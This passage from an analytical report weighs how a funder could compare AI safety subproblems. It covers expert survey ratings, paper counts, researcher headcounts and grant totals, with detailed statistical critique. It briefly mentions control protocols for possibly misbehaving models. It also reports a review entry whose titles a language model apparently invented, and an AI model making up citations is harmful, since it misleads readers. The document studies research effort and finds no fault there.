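| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 | 54 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

Experts rated evaluation and monitoring highest. By the researchers' count, six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The top area is predicting which abilities will appear as models grow. Work on how several AI agents interact also scored well, while theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom.

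The foundation's choice between interpretability and formal verification depends on which interpretability proposal it is considering. Checking whether interpretability methods give reliable answers ranked 13th, far ahead of formal verification. Tracing the features and circuits inside a model, which many people think of as interpretability, ranked 60th, slightly behind formal verification. The survey shows this difference because it rated the two topics separately.

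### What the rows cover

The word "reliability" is in the survey's subtitle, but none of the 105 areas is about measuring how often a system fails over a given period. Fault tolerance isn't a separate area either, though the descriptions of other areas include parts of it. Robotics safety includes "fail-safe mechanisms", but too few people rated it for it to be ranked. Two of the areas on interacting agents, ranked 8th and 11th, include failures that several AI systems share, for instance because they run on the same underlying model. Control mechanisms for untrusted models, ranked 15th, are protocols for getting safe results from a model that may be misbehaving, much as the payment gate blocks a bad payment regardless of why the agent requested it.

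These three results are weak evidence that fault tolerance deserves more money, because respondents gave a single rating to each group of topics. An expert who rated the security of interacting agents highly might have been thinking of shared failures, or of attacks on the messages the agents send each other.

The formal verification row has a different problem, because it leaves out some of the easier work. Its description covers proofs that "AI models and algorithms" meet strict criteria, including resistance to hostile inputs. A proof about the payment gate, which is ordinary software, doesn't clearly belong there. Similar work is listed under security, where the area on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) includes formal verification of how companies generate and store encryption keys. That area scored 4.50 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and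 came 31st. So formal verification's 54th place is mostly a judgement on proofs about AI models themselves, and it isn't a good reason to reject a proposal to verify the conventional software around them.

Verifiable architectures, in 45th place, are AI systems designed from the start to make proofs about them possible. One example in the description is a system that plans using an explicit model of the world. Designing such a system is more ambitious than checking a finished neural network, and respondents disagreed about this area more than any other.

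### How far to trust the order

The top area's perfect importance score comes from three people. Four people rated its tractability, so at least one of them didn't rate its importance. If that person had given importance a 3, the area's promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.1, level with fifth place. A 1 would have lowered it to 17, level with fifteenth.

Some of the other high scores are much more certain. Sixteen people rated the detection of latent capabilities, and they mostly agreed. Their importance ratings averaged 4.38, and the variance, a measure of their spread, was only 0.38. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 either side of the average. The foundation can be fairly confident that specialists in evaluation think this work is important, even if its true rank isn't sixth.

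The importance ratings for verifiable architectures had a variance of 2.63. With 12 raters, the standard error of the average is the square root of 2.63/12, or about 0.47. The 95 percent interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side of the average, from 2.9 to 4.9. The interval for tractability runs from 2.2 to 4.4. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the interval for promise runs from about 7.6 to 18.5. If the other scores stayed the same, the area could rank anywhere from 7th to 73rd.

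The raters also disagreed sharply about the area's importance, though their average score of 3.92 suggests mild approval. Only two sets of 12 whole-number ratings fit the published average and variance. In one, eight people strongly agreed that the area was important, three disagreed and one strongly disagreed. In the other, seven strongly agreed, two agreed, one disagreed and two strongly disagreed. Nobody was neutral in either case. Most of these experts were enthusiastic, and the rest thought the work wouldn't do much to reduce severe harm.

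They were also divided on tractability. The only set of ratings that fits has five people strongly agreeing that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreeing, two neutral, one disagreeing and three strongly disagreeing. The foundation would learn more by asking these people why they chose their ratings than by collecting more ratings.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance rating by the average tractability rating. When raters are this divided, multiplying each person's two ratings first and then averaging the results can give a different score. For verifiable architectures, that score would be between 11.25 and 15.3, assuming the same 12 people answered both questions. It would be 15.3 if the people who thought the area important also thought it tractable, which would put it in about 26th place if the other scores stayed the same.

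Formal verification isn't among the ten areas with the most disagreement, so its score probably reflects a more widely shared view. But with so few raters, its lead of 0.23 over interpretability foundations means almost nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues meant to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions in the survey's list of the fifteen most promising, but two of the fifteen have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Exactly fifteen areas do meet the standard, including the ones that ranked 16th and 19th.

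### Who rated what

Each area had its own group of raters. Four people rated tests of cyberattack skills, and perhaps none of them also rated formal verification. Comparing the two scores assumes that both groups meant the same thing by "agree".

Researchers probably think the field they chose is important, and the survey mainly recruited people who had published in the areas it covered. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking would still be right, but specialists in some fields may be more optimistic than others. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own work. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a strong signal. The result is less impressive given that each respondent rated about ten areas, mostly from their own specialism.

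This bias should have raised formal verification's scores, so its low tractability score is more significant. However, formal verification shared a category with verifiable architectures, decision theory, control theory and two other theoretical areas. Between 10 and 12 people rated the importance of each of the six areas, so most of them probably rated all six, regardless of which they knew best. Some of the doubts about formal verification may therefore have come from people with no experience using proof tools, such as some decision theorists.

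Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84 percent gave machine learning or computer science as their main field. The form had no separate option for safety or reliability engineering, so it's unclear whether anyone who had certified an aircraft or a nuclear plant took part. Their absence would weaken judgments about redundancy much more than predictions of what models can do.

### What the numbers measure

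Promise is calculated by multiplying ratings as if they were quantities, but the ratings only put answers in order. Nobody has established that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as big as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", or that a 4 is worth twice a 2. Even the choice of 1 as the lowest number affects the ranking. Access control and interface hardening ranked 44th and verifiable architectures 45th, with scores that both round to 13.06. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, their scores would be 6.56 and 6.81, and verifiable architectures would rank higher.

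A bigger problem is that agreement ratings measure how sure experts are of progress rather than how large the progress would be. An expert might be certain that $10 million would noticeably improve tests of cyberattack skills, but think it had a one in five chance of producing a breakthrough in formal verification. She would probably give the tests a 5 and verification a 2, even if the breakthrough would be worth a hundred times as much. The word "measurable" may tilt the answers further toward evaluation research, since its product is a measurement.

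The scale also can't measure differences between areas larger than a factor of 25. Taken literally, the ratings make the top area only 4.6 times as promising as the bottom one. 80,000 Hours wants a factor of 100 before it is reasonably confident in a ranking, and this survey couldn't have found a difference that large even if one exists.

### What $10 million over two years leaves out and includes

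A two-year limit puts research that takes a decade at a disadvantage. Formal verification ranked 43rd of the 76 areas on importance but joint 61st on tractability, so a longer horizon or a larger sum might have helped it. A tractability score of 4 would have raised it to 27th, a large improvement, but the respondents' doubts about its importance would still have kept it out of the top group.

O'Brien and colleagues recognise that their question disadvantages long or expensive projects, and they list nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance despite lower tractability. Most are in security, such as controlling access to model weights and checking the supply chain for hardware and software. They suggest that governments could fund these on a larger scale. Formal verification is not on this list either, because its importance score is 3.82.

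The survey's version of tractability already includes neglectedness, because the question is about a fixed $10 million instead of a proportional increase in effort. Formal verification therefore needs no extra credit for being neglected, even though promise has only two factors and the usual formula has three. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the field spends ten times as much on interpretability as on formal verification, and the two are otherwise alike. If returns held steady, the same $10 million would solve ten times as large a share of verification as of interpretability.

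So an expert who took the question literally would rate verification as much more tractable than interpretability, only because it gets less money. Multiplying that rating by importance gives the good done by the next $10 million, which is what the foundation wants to know. Multiplying by neglectedness as well would count the small budget twice.

Respondents may not have taken the question literally. The survey didn't tell them how much each area already receives, and some probably considered only how hard the problem is. The foundation could find out by asking the same people what $10 million would achieve and what a 10 percent increase would achieve. If their answers didn't change with the size of the current budget, they were ignoring how neglected each area is.

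The survey can't show that an area is underfunded, because it didn't measure spending in any of the 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities as "undercapitalized" relative to their importance. They base this on the high ratings and on comments from five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work, who said that a lack of money for top talent was the main bottleneck. They may be right, but high ratings show that experts want more of something, and experts could want more work in an area that is already well funded.

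### Security priorities in 2026

The ratings also predate a lot of progress in AI. O'Brien and colleagues noted in their report that new problems had appeared since the survey closed, including some from models that use more computing power to reason before answering.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises a newer exercise, a 2026 paper that Irregular wrote with RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and several others. More than 20 experts from AI companies, other industry, government and academia contributed. The paper separately lists the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective ones, a distinction similar to that between the value of solving a whole problem and the value of spending one more dollar on it.

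The most cost-effective priorities were basic shared resources, such as common assessment methods and incident response practices. The most important priorities tended to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. One example is confidential computing, which keeps data and model weights secret even while a computer is using them. The 2025 respondents also rated it higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43). Two groups of experts therefore agree that some of the most important security work is too big for a small grant, though the groups may overlap.

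The company Irregular works on AI security with AI developers, businesses and governments, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that the subject needs more money. RAND's involvement makes this less of a worry, and the interest wouldn't obviously favour one security problem over another. But the lists cover only security. The foundation could use them to choose between two security projects, but not to judge whether either would do more good than research on formal verification or interpretability.

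## Measuring research output by counting papers

The foundation still needs an estimate of R, the effort each subproblem receives now. Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public and dated, and language models can now sort tens of thousands of them.

To measure research output by counting papers, researchers have to choose a set of papers, define safety, divide the safety papers into subproblems, check the labels and calculate the shares. Recent counts differ in how they handle these steps, and their estimates of safety's share of research range from about 2 percent to 12.5 percent.

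### Choosing the papers

A count published in 2026 covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, have accepted since 2019. A language model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. In 2019 the conferences accepted nine safety papers, 0.3 percent of that year's total. In 2026 ICLR and ICML accepted 999, or 8.3 percent of their total, with NeurIPS still to come.

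The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers far more. It tracks AI articles with an English title or abstract, wherever they appeared. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the number of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, roughly 2 percent of AI research. The latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with an American author. These are 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all, about as many as the three conferences together accepted on every subject.

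Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied a narrower set of institutions. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They labelled 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

| Papers examined | Total | Safety papers | Share |
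|---|---|---|---|
| Three machine learning conferences, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| ETO: AI research in English, 2018–2023 | roughly 2 million | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues: generative AI at 11 institutions, 2020–2025 | 9,439 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

ETO finds by far the most safety papers, but its safety share is the lowest because it divides by all research labeled AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine alone between 2019 and 2024. Safety is only 2 percent of AI research by this measure, and much of the other 98 percent is work such as using AI to read X-rays.

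The choice of papers also affects which subproblems look neglected. The conference count has only nine papers on the control of untrusted models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, lists 22 outputs on control from a single year. It includes blog posts and preprints (papers posted online before a journal or conference accepts them), where much of the work on control appears.

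Counting only papers from organisations that specialise in AI safety, which are easy to identify, would make almost every subproblem look more neglected than it is, because most of the growth in safety papers now comes from researchers outside those organisations. For the conference count, a full-text search for these organisations and their funders confirmed a link in about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers. The linked papers made up five of nine in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. The search is estimated to have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which isn't enough to change the overall pattern.

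### Deciding what counts as safety

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, and the "test, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems in use. It excludes research agendas and most work on public policy. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify, so the count probably misses some of the theoretical work that Soares and Fallenstein called for.

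In the conference count, the language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, meaning misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and XAI (explainable AI, which tries to give users reasons for a system's outputs). ETO would count a paper that measures how often a medical AI system fails in hospitals as safety research, but in the conference count it would most likely go under reliability. So the foundation can't use the conference figures to judge whether reliability is neglected, because the count treats reliability and safety as separate classes.

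Other studies define the field differently. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers unintended behaviour, which excludes deliberate criminal use of a working system. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled a combined set of 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics to study the tensions between the two.

The definition of safety research affects the field's measured growth as well as its measured size. By ETO's broad definition, the number of safety papers published each year roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. The conference count rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, an elevenfold increase in four years. Part of the reason may be that a definition focused on today's most advanced systems fits very little research from 2019. Researchers were already studying hostile inputs and explanations by then,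 but a classifier could easily put that work in another category.

Strauss and colleagues filtered papers in two steps. They first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained one of 23 terms, such as "safety", "control", "risk" or "testing", and about half the papers passed. A language model then rejected most of those, leaving 1,178. With the keywords alone, they would have concluded that about half of all research on generative AI was about safety, instead of an eighth.

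The terms don't include "verification", "reliability" or "fault", although the study is about safety and reliability. Most papers on those topics probably contain another word on the list, so the omission may not have excluded many. An earlier filter matters more, because a paper from the main database had to mention something like "language model", "transformer" or "foundation model" to enter the collection. That filter could exclude a proof that an aircraft controller built on a small neural network never gives a dangerous command, and it would admit a paper on electrical transformers.

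### Sorting safety papers into subproblems

The conference count divides its safety papers into 17 subdomains. The table shows the six largest and two small ones.

| Subdomain | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
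| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| The other nine | 231 | 9.9% |

No subdomain is called verification or fault tolerance. A proof that small changes to an image can't fool a network would probably be counted under adversarial robustness, and a verified filter on a model's outputs under safeguards. Other proofs may not be classified as safety research. Fault tolerance papers might be split among safeguards, monitoring and control. We therefore can't estimate the number of verification papers from the table, which would look much the same with five or a hundred.

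The underlying data are public, so the foundation could search all 55,794 titles and abstracts for phrases like "formal verification" and "certified". It would have to read the results, because machine learning researchers also use "verification" for checking facts and for recognising a speaker's voice. The foundation would learn more about the neglect of verification from a day or two of this work than from the published categories.

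Arb Research's review comes closer to having a category for it. The review groups work from December 2024 to November 2025 by research agenda, including guaranteed-safe AI. This agenda aims to have AI systems produce outputs, such as computer code, that provably meet a formal specification, or to build a gatekeeper that lets only provably safe actions through. The payment gate is a small gatekeeper of this kind.

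The review lists five outputs under guaranteed-safe AI, 44 under sparse coding (an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once) and 57 under red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Formal verification looks very neglected by these counts, and it may well be. But the five outputs include a workshop report and a post on one person's beliefs about formal methods. Going by their titles, the other three are two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and a set of software tools.

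The larger numbers have problems too. Two of the 57 red-teaming entries appear twice, which leaves 55, and one of those is a funder's list of research it wants to pay for. Arb Research can also list the same work under several agendas, and it heads each list "Some outputs". These are reading lists, so their lengths are not complete counts.

The ratio also depends on how agendas are grouped. The review has separate headings for proofs that a safety method works given unlimited resources (four outputs) and for checking that an agent stays safe when it modifies itself (four). Adding both to guaranteed-safe AI raises its count from five to 13. Interpretability has about 200 entries spread over 14 headings, so sparse coding accounts for less than a quarter of them.

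The foundation could see how this affects a decision by putting the numbers into the earlier formula, w/R, with the same invented weights of 0.2 for verification and 0.4 for interpretability.

| What counts as verification | What counts as interpretability | Advantage of verification for the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 outputs, three agendas | 44, sparse coding only | 1.7 times |
| 5, guaranteed-safe AI only | 44, sparse coding only | 4.4 times |
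| 5, guaranteed-safe AI only | about 200, all headings | about 20 times |

The first row is close to a tie and the last strongly favors verification, even though the research is the same in both. The weights should change when the boundaries do, but people are likely to update only the counts, because the counts look like data and the weights are guesses.

### Checking the labels

Any classifier makes mistakes, and they matter most when the target papers are rare. Suppose that 2,000 of the 55,794 conference papers are really about safety, and that a model correctly identifies 90 percent of these but wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest. It would list 1,800 real safety papers and 538 others. The total of 2,338 would be very close to the published 2,328, even though 23 percent of the listed papers wouldn't be about safety.

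The total is also wrong for a small subproblem. Suppose 30 of the papers are about formal verification, and the model again recognises 90 percent of them but wrongly accepts only one in a thousand of the rest. It will count 27 correct papers and 56 incorrect ones, and the foundation would think the area was nearly three times its actual size.

Somebody who knows the error rates can correct for this. Let N be the number of papers examined, C the number the classifier accepts, t the fraction of relevant papers it recognises and f the fraction of irrelevant papers it accepts. If T is the true number of relevant papers, then C = tT + f(N − T), so

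T = (C − fN) ÷ (t − f).

With the figures in the safety example, (2,338 − 558) ÷ 0.89 gives back the 2,000.

Measuring t and f is hard because a person would have to read a random sample of the papers the model rejected, and almost all of these would be irrelevant. If she read 300 and found no safety paper, she could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of the rejected papers were about safety. In the conference count, the model rejected 53,466 papers, so it could still have missed as many as 535. For a rare topic, it makes more sense to search the rejected papers for likely words and read whatever turns up, which at least gives a minimum figure.

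Some published counts are easier to check than others. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology label articles by hand as relevant or irrelevant, revising the definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple rules, mostly keywords, and kept those whose labels were correct at least 74 percent of the time. It used the rules to label a larger set of articles, trained its classifier on those labels, and tested it on articles it had set aside. The 74 percent figure is a minimum for each rule and doesn't measure the finished classifier's accuracy. ETO calls its counts estimates and says the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

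The conference count includes the full instructions given to the model and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, which makes individual mistakes easy to find. Its compilers call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy". Those classes include truthfulness and reliability, so the boundary is least clear where the foundation needs a clear answer. Strauss and colleagues' paper is less clear about its method, since it names three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different passages.

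Arb Research used language models to filter and sort more than 3,000 links. This caused what it calls systematic omissions, so people then went through the remaining links by hand. They spent about two hours on each research agenda and say they aren't specialists in most of the agendas.

Some errors got through anyway. A commenter whose own group's work was in the review found that all three outputs under one heading had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post. A critique in the same section didn't seem to exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. The false titles don't change the number of outputs, since the links led to real work, but they suggest that nobody had checked those entries against the linked pages, and they would mislead anyone who sorted the list by title.

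### Turning counts into shares

Strauss and colleagues' paper is best known for finding that little research covers what happens after a company releases a model. They argue that research concentrates on training models to behave and testing them in the laboratory, while products already in use harm people. To measure the gap, they searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright, advertising and hiring, factual and coding errors, and standards and audits. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. Six company papers covered topics like persuasion and flattery, and no paper in the whole collection covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

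Those percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, including ones unrelated to safety. Companies and universities together have 284 matching papers out of 5,105, or 5.6 percent. The totals are lower than 9,439 because Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. Strauss and colleagues also report what fraction of the matching papers in each area they had labelled as safety research. If those fractions hold for the adjusted totals and the areas don't overlap, about 114 of the 693 safety papers, or roughly 16 percent, concern one of these areas.

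A share of 16 percent suggests neglect much less strongly than 4 percent does. Neither figure shows how much research there should be, so the argument has to depend on the harms themselves, and Strauss and colleagues do cite lawsuits over a chatbot's alleged part in teenagers' self-harm. The result also depends on the search terms, which for medicine covered only hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so a paper about patients or diagnosis wouldn't count unless it also used one of those words.

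The study found 52 papers on problems directly related to reliability: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), coding errors and factual errors. These papers made up about 1 percent of the total, and only 55 percent of them were in the safety and reliability group, even though the study has "reliability" in its subtitle.

Allowing only one label per paper also distorted the counts. Strauss and colleagues sorted the safety papers into eight categories, and the category for risks after release included flattery and persuasion. Several papers on these subjects were labeled as alignment instead. The researchers noticed this and partly corrected for it with the separate keyword search. Fault tolerance would be undercounted in the same way, because a paper on backup safeguards for agents is also about agents, security and testing.

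Counting citations instead of papers can reverse a result. Across all their generative AI research, the universities produced 70 percent of the papers, but the companies received 60 percent of the citations. Citation totals can also depend on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues' data lack the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. They recorded 17,709 citations to OpenAI's other work, so the omission lowered the company's total by more than two fifths.

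Shares can also change when the database does. In ETO's previous edition, 30 percent of safety articles had American authors, compared with 21 percent in the latest. The two editions share five of their six years, so American research can't really have shrunk that much. The likelier explanation is that ETO had improved its records of where authors work. The new database may also account for part of the rise from 45,000 to 56,000 articles. Arb Research likewise gives two reasons why its own count rose from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025: "We looked harder and the field has grown."

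### Quality, unpublished work and other fields

A count treats every paper as one unit, although some take a few weeks and others several years. If ten researchers who attack models each publish two papers a year, and ten who prove theorems about software each publish one every two years, the first group produces 20 papers a year and the second produces five. A foundation that measured effort by papers would conclude that the second area was four times as neglected, although both have the same number of researchers. Arb Research's own staffing estimate for guaranteed-safe AI, 10 to 100 full-time equivalents, is hard to reconcile with five outputs in a year unless researchers in that area also publish slowly or the list omits many outputs.

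Weighting papers by citations is a poor way to correct a paper count. Citations measure how much attention a paper got, and a subproblem with few researchers has few people to cite its papers. A foundation that used these weights would make small areas look even smaller, and might count their neglect twice, once in the number of papers and again in the citations to each.

A lot of safety work never becomes a paper. ETO's *Documentation* points out that companies and militaries keep much of their research private, and that nobody knows how much there is. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and say the company may have been withholding research for competitive reasons. This possibility weakens their argument about research after release, because companies can watch their products fail in use every day and may study those failures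 closely without telling anyone. Strauss and colleagues would reply that outsiders can't rely on research they can't see. That is a good reason to demand access to the data, but it doesn't show how much effort the subject receives.

Paper counts can miss even published work because of its format. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the long documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests. According to Arb Research, OpenAI's system cards now contain a large part of the company's public safety work. Strauss and colleagues took some of their data from an earlier count of company papers by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, which covered only technical work before release.

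For verification and fault tolerance, the biggest omission is probably work in other parts of computer science. Researchers who prove properties of software tend to publish at conferences on programming languages, operating systems and computer-aided verification. Fault-tolerance researchers have their own long-running conference on dependable systems. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, presented their proof at a symposium on operating systems in 2009. None of these venues is among the three in the conference count. Arb Research deliberately leaves out secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, where some of the verified software that protects AI systems would belong.

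ETO's database includes many of these venues, but ETO runs its safety classifier only on articles already identified as AI research. If an engineer proved that the payment gate could never pay an invoice twice, her paper would be about a small conventional program and a ledger, so ETO would have no reason to label it AI research. The paper would add nothing to any count of safety research, even if every company with a bill-paying agent used her proof.

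## Measuring effort by counting people and money

Counting people avoids one problem with counting papers, because someone who publishes every two years counts as much as someone who publishes every six months. A headcount can also include engineers who never publish. But nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so anyone who wants a headcount has to compile it by hand.

### How to build a headcount

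Analysts usually measure effort by listing the organisations that work on AI safety, estimating how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each employs, and assigning each organisation to an area. Two people who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one FTE.

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) took the first two steps. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out subjects like bias and self-driving car safety. This definition affects the foundation's question because it excludes an engineer who makes self-driving cars more reliable, even if her methods would also work for an AI agent that pays bills.

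In order of preference, he used staff pages, asked employees, counted the people named on an organisation's safety publications, or used LinkedIn. Counting names on publications has the same problems as counting papers, since it misses researchers who publish nothing. He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 people in non-technical work such as policy.

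To get the range, he added up the lowest plausible figure for each of 22 groups, and then the highest. The true total would be at one of the two ends only if his estimates were too high for every group or too low for every group. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 200 to 375. Neither range accounts for groups missing from his list, and he warned that there were probably some.

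The largest group was "Other", with 80 people, most of them independent researchers and students who post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. In an earlier version he had counted the forum's authors as a separate group, but a reader pointed out that this counted many of the top authors twice, because they already worked at organisations on the list. He then looked up each author by hand. Another reader thought that the non-technical total, at that point 93, should be about 55, mainly because several policy institutes had few staff who worked on AI safety. After several corrections the total was 86, still far from that reader's estimate, although both people had access to the same websites.

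### The 2025 count by area

An update in September 2025 also took the third step. It estimated that the field had about 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones. The table adds up the FTEs at technical organisations by the area assigned to each organisation. Its rows sum to 624, slightly more than the published total.

| Area | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
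| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Provably safe AI | 1 | 0.2% |
| Nine other areas | 48 | 8% |

The table puts a third of the field under "miscellaneous", so it can't show how neglected any single subproblem is. It has no row for reliability or fault tolerance. Only one person in the world appears to be working on formal verification.

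The one person counted under verification is at ARIA, a British government agency whose Safeguarded AI programme funds research by other teams. The count presumably includes only ARIA's own staff. Other people who work on verification are counted under different areas, because each organisation is assigned only one. Arb Research names the non-profit LawZero and the physicist Max Tegmark among those working on guaranteed-safe AI, but the headcount lists LawZero's 10 FTEs under miscellaneous research and the 5 in Tegmark's group under interpretability. Moving both groups would raise verification from 1 to 16, though some of those 15 people surely work on other things too.

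Under the same rule, all 40 FTEs at the AI company Anthropic count as interpretability, and they make up a third of the interpretability total. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including teams for control, evaluations and safeguards. If only half of the 40 work on interpretability, the interpretability row falls from 122 to 102, and the control row might well double.

The counts also contain ordinary mistakes. Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, appears twice, with 10 FTEs and then with 40. The non-technical list counts 25 FTEs at a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from very advanced AI. Errors like these hardly change the total, but a single entry can double or erase the count for a subproblem with 10 or 20 people.

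The two counts may not give a reliable growth rate. The rise from 277 in 2022 to 620 in 2025 implies growth of about 31 percent a year, but a curve fitted to the 2025 data, using the year each organisation was founded, gives 21 percent. Part of the difference comes from changes to the list. The 2025 version has no row for the 80 people counted under "Other" in 2022, but it adds groups that existed before 2022 and weren't counted then, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs.

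### How one agenda can have 500 people

Arb Research estimated effort by research agenda instead of by organisation. It estimated that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour by rewarding better outputs. Post-training teams at most AI companies do this work when they turn a raw model into a product. The estimate for this one agenda is nearly as large as the total that McAleese's update found for the whole technical field.

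The update counted people whose main job is safety, which gave 15 FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. Arb Research instead counted people by the work they do. Someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is working on alignment in the ordinary sense, since she is making a model do what people want, but her employer would pay for that work even if nobody had ever worried about AI risk.

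Both numbers could be correct, and which one the foundation should use depends on the grant it is considering. For a grant in alignment training, it should count the 500, but only the part of their work that would help with more dangerous systems. If that is 10 percent, they would add 50 FTEs. For a grant in formal verification, it can ignore them. Adding 500 people to the field would cut verification's share from 16 in 624, or 2.6 percent, to 1.4 percent, but a subproblem's share of the field is of very little use to a funder. The value of the next unit of effort on verification is w/R, where R is the effort on verification itself, and post-training teams don't change that.

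There is a similar disagreement about counting university researchers. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the 2025 figure actually counts people at AI safety organisations. Many researchers work on safety full-time in ordinary computer science departments, and he expected these omissions to outweigh the overcounting. The conference count supports him, since most of its safety papers had no link to specialist organisations or their funders.

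For guaranteed-safe AI, Arb Research's estimate is 10 to 100 FTEs. With the invented weights from earlier, 0.2 for verification and 0.4 for interpretability, and 122 FTEs in interpretability, the next person would do this much good in verification relative to interpretability:

| FTEs in verification | Where the number comes from | Advantage of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 headcount as published | 61 times |
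| 16 | The same headcount with two groups moved | 3.8 times |
| 100 | Top of Arb Research's range | 0.6 times |

The first row would justify spending all the money on verification, and the last would justify spending it all on interpretability. The middle row seems the most reasonable of the three, because the first leaves out people whom the count lists under other headings. The middle row still omits anyone who verifies conventional software outside AI safety.

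Arb Research's ranges are rough guesses, and many of them span a factor of ten. Its estimate for control is 5 to 50 FTEs, so control could have five times as many people as guaranteed-safe AI or a twentieth as many. Adding the ranges together is also unsafe because the categories may overlap. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" each give 30 to 60 FTEs and list the same ten names, so a combined total of 60 to 120 may count the same people twice.

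### Adding up grants

Money is harder to count than people, although some of it is better documented. The large philanthropic funders publish databases of their grants, so an analyst can add up the AI safety grants by year. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given about $336 million to AI safety by the beginning of 2025, roughly 12 percent of all its donations, including about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, gave about $4 million.

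Yearly totals depend on when the analyst counts a grant. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, $11 million over five years. If the analyst counts it all in 2021, the centre seems to receive nothing for the next four years, although it has about $2.2 million a year to spend. These distortions average out across a large field, but a subproblem with one big grant will look heavily funded in the first year and unfunded in the next.

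A few unusual donations can also dominate funding totals. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in its history. Analysts sensibly leave this donation out when looking for trends, but the institute has been able to spend from it ever since.

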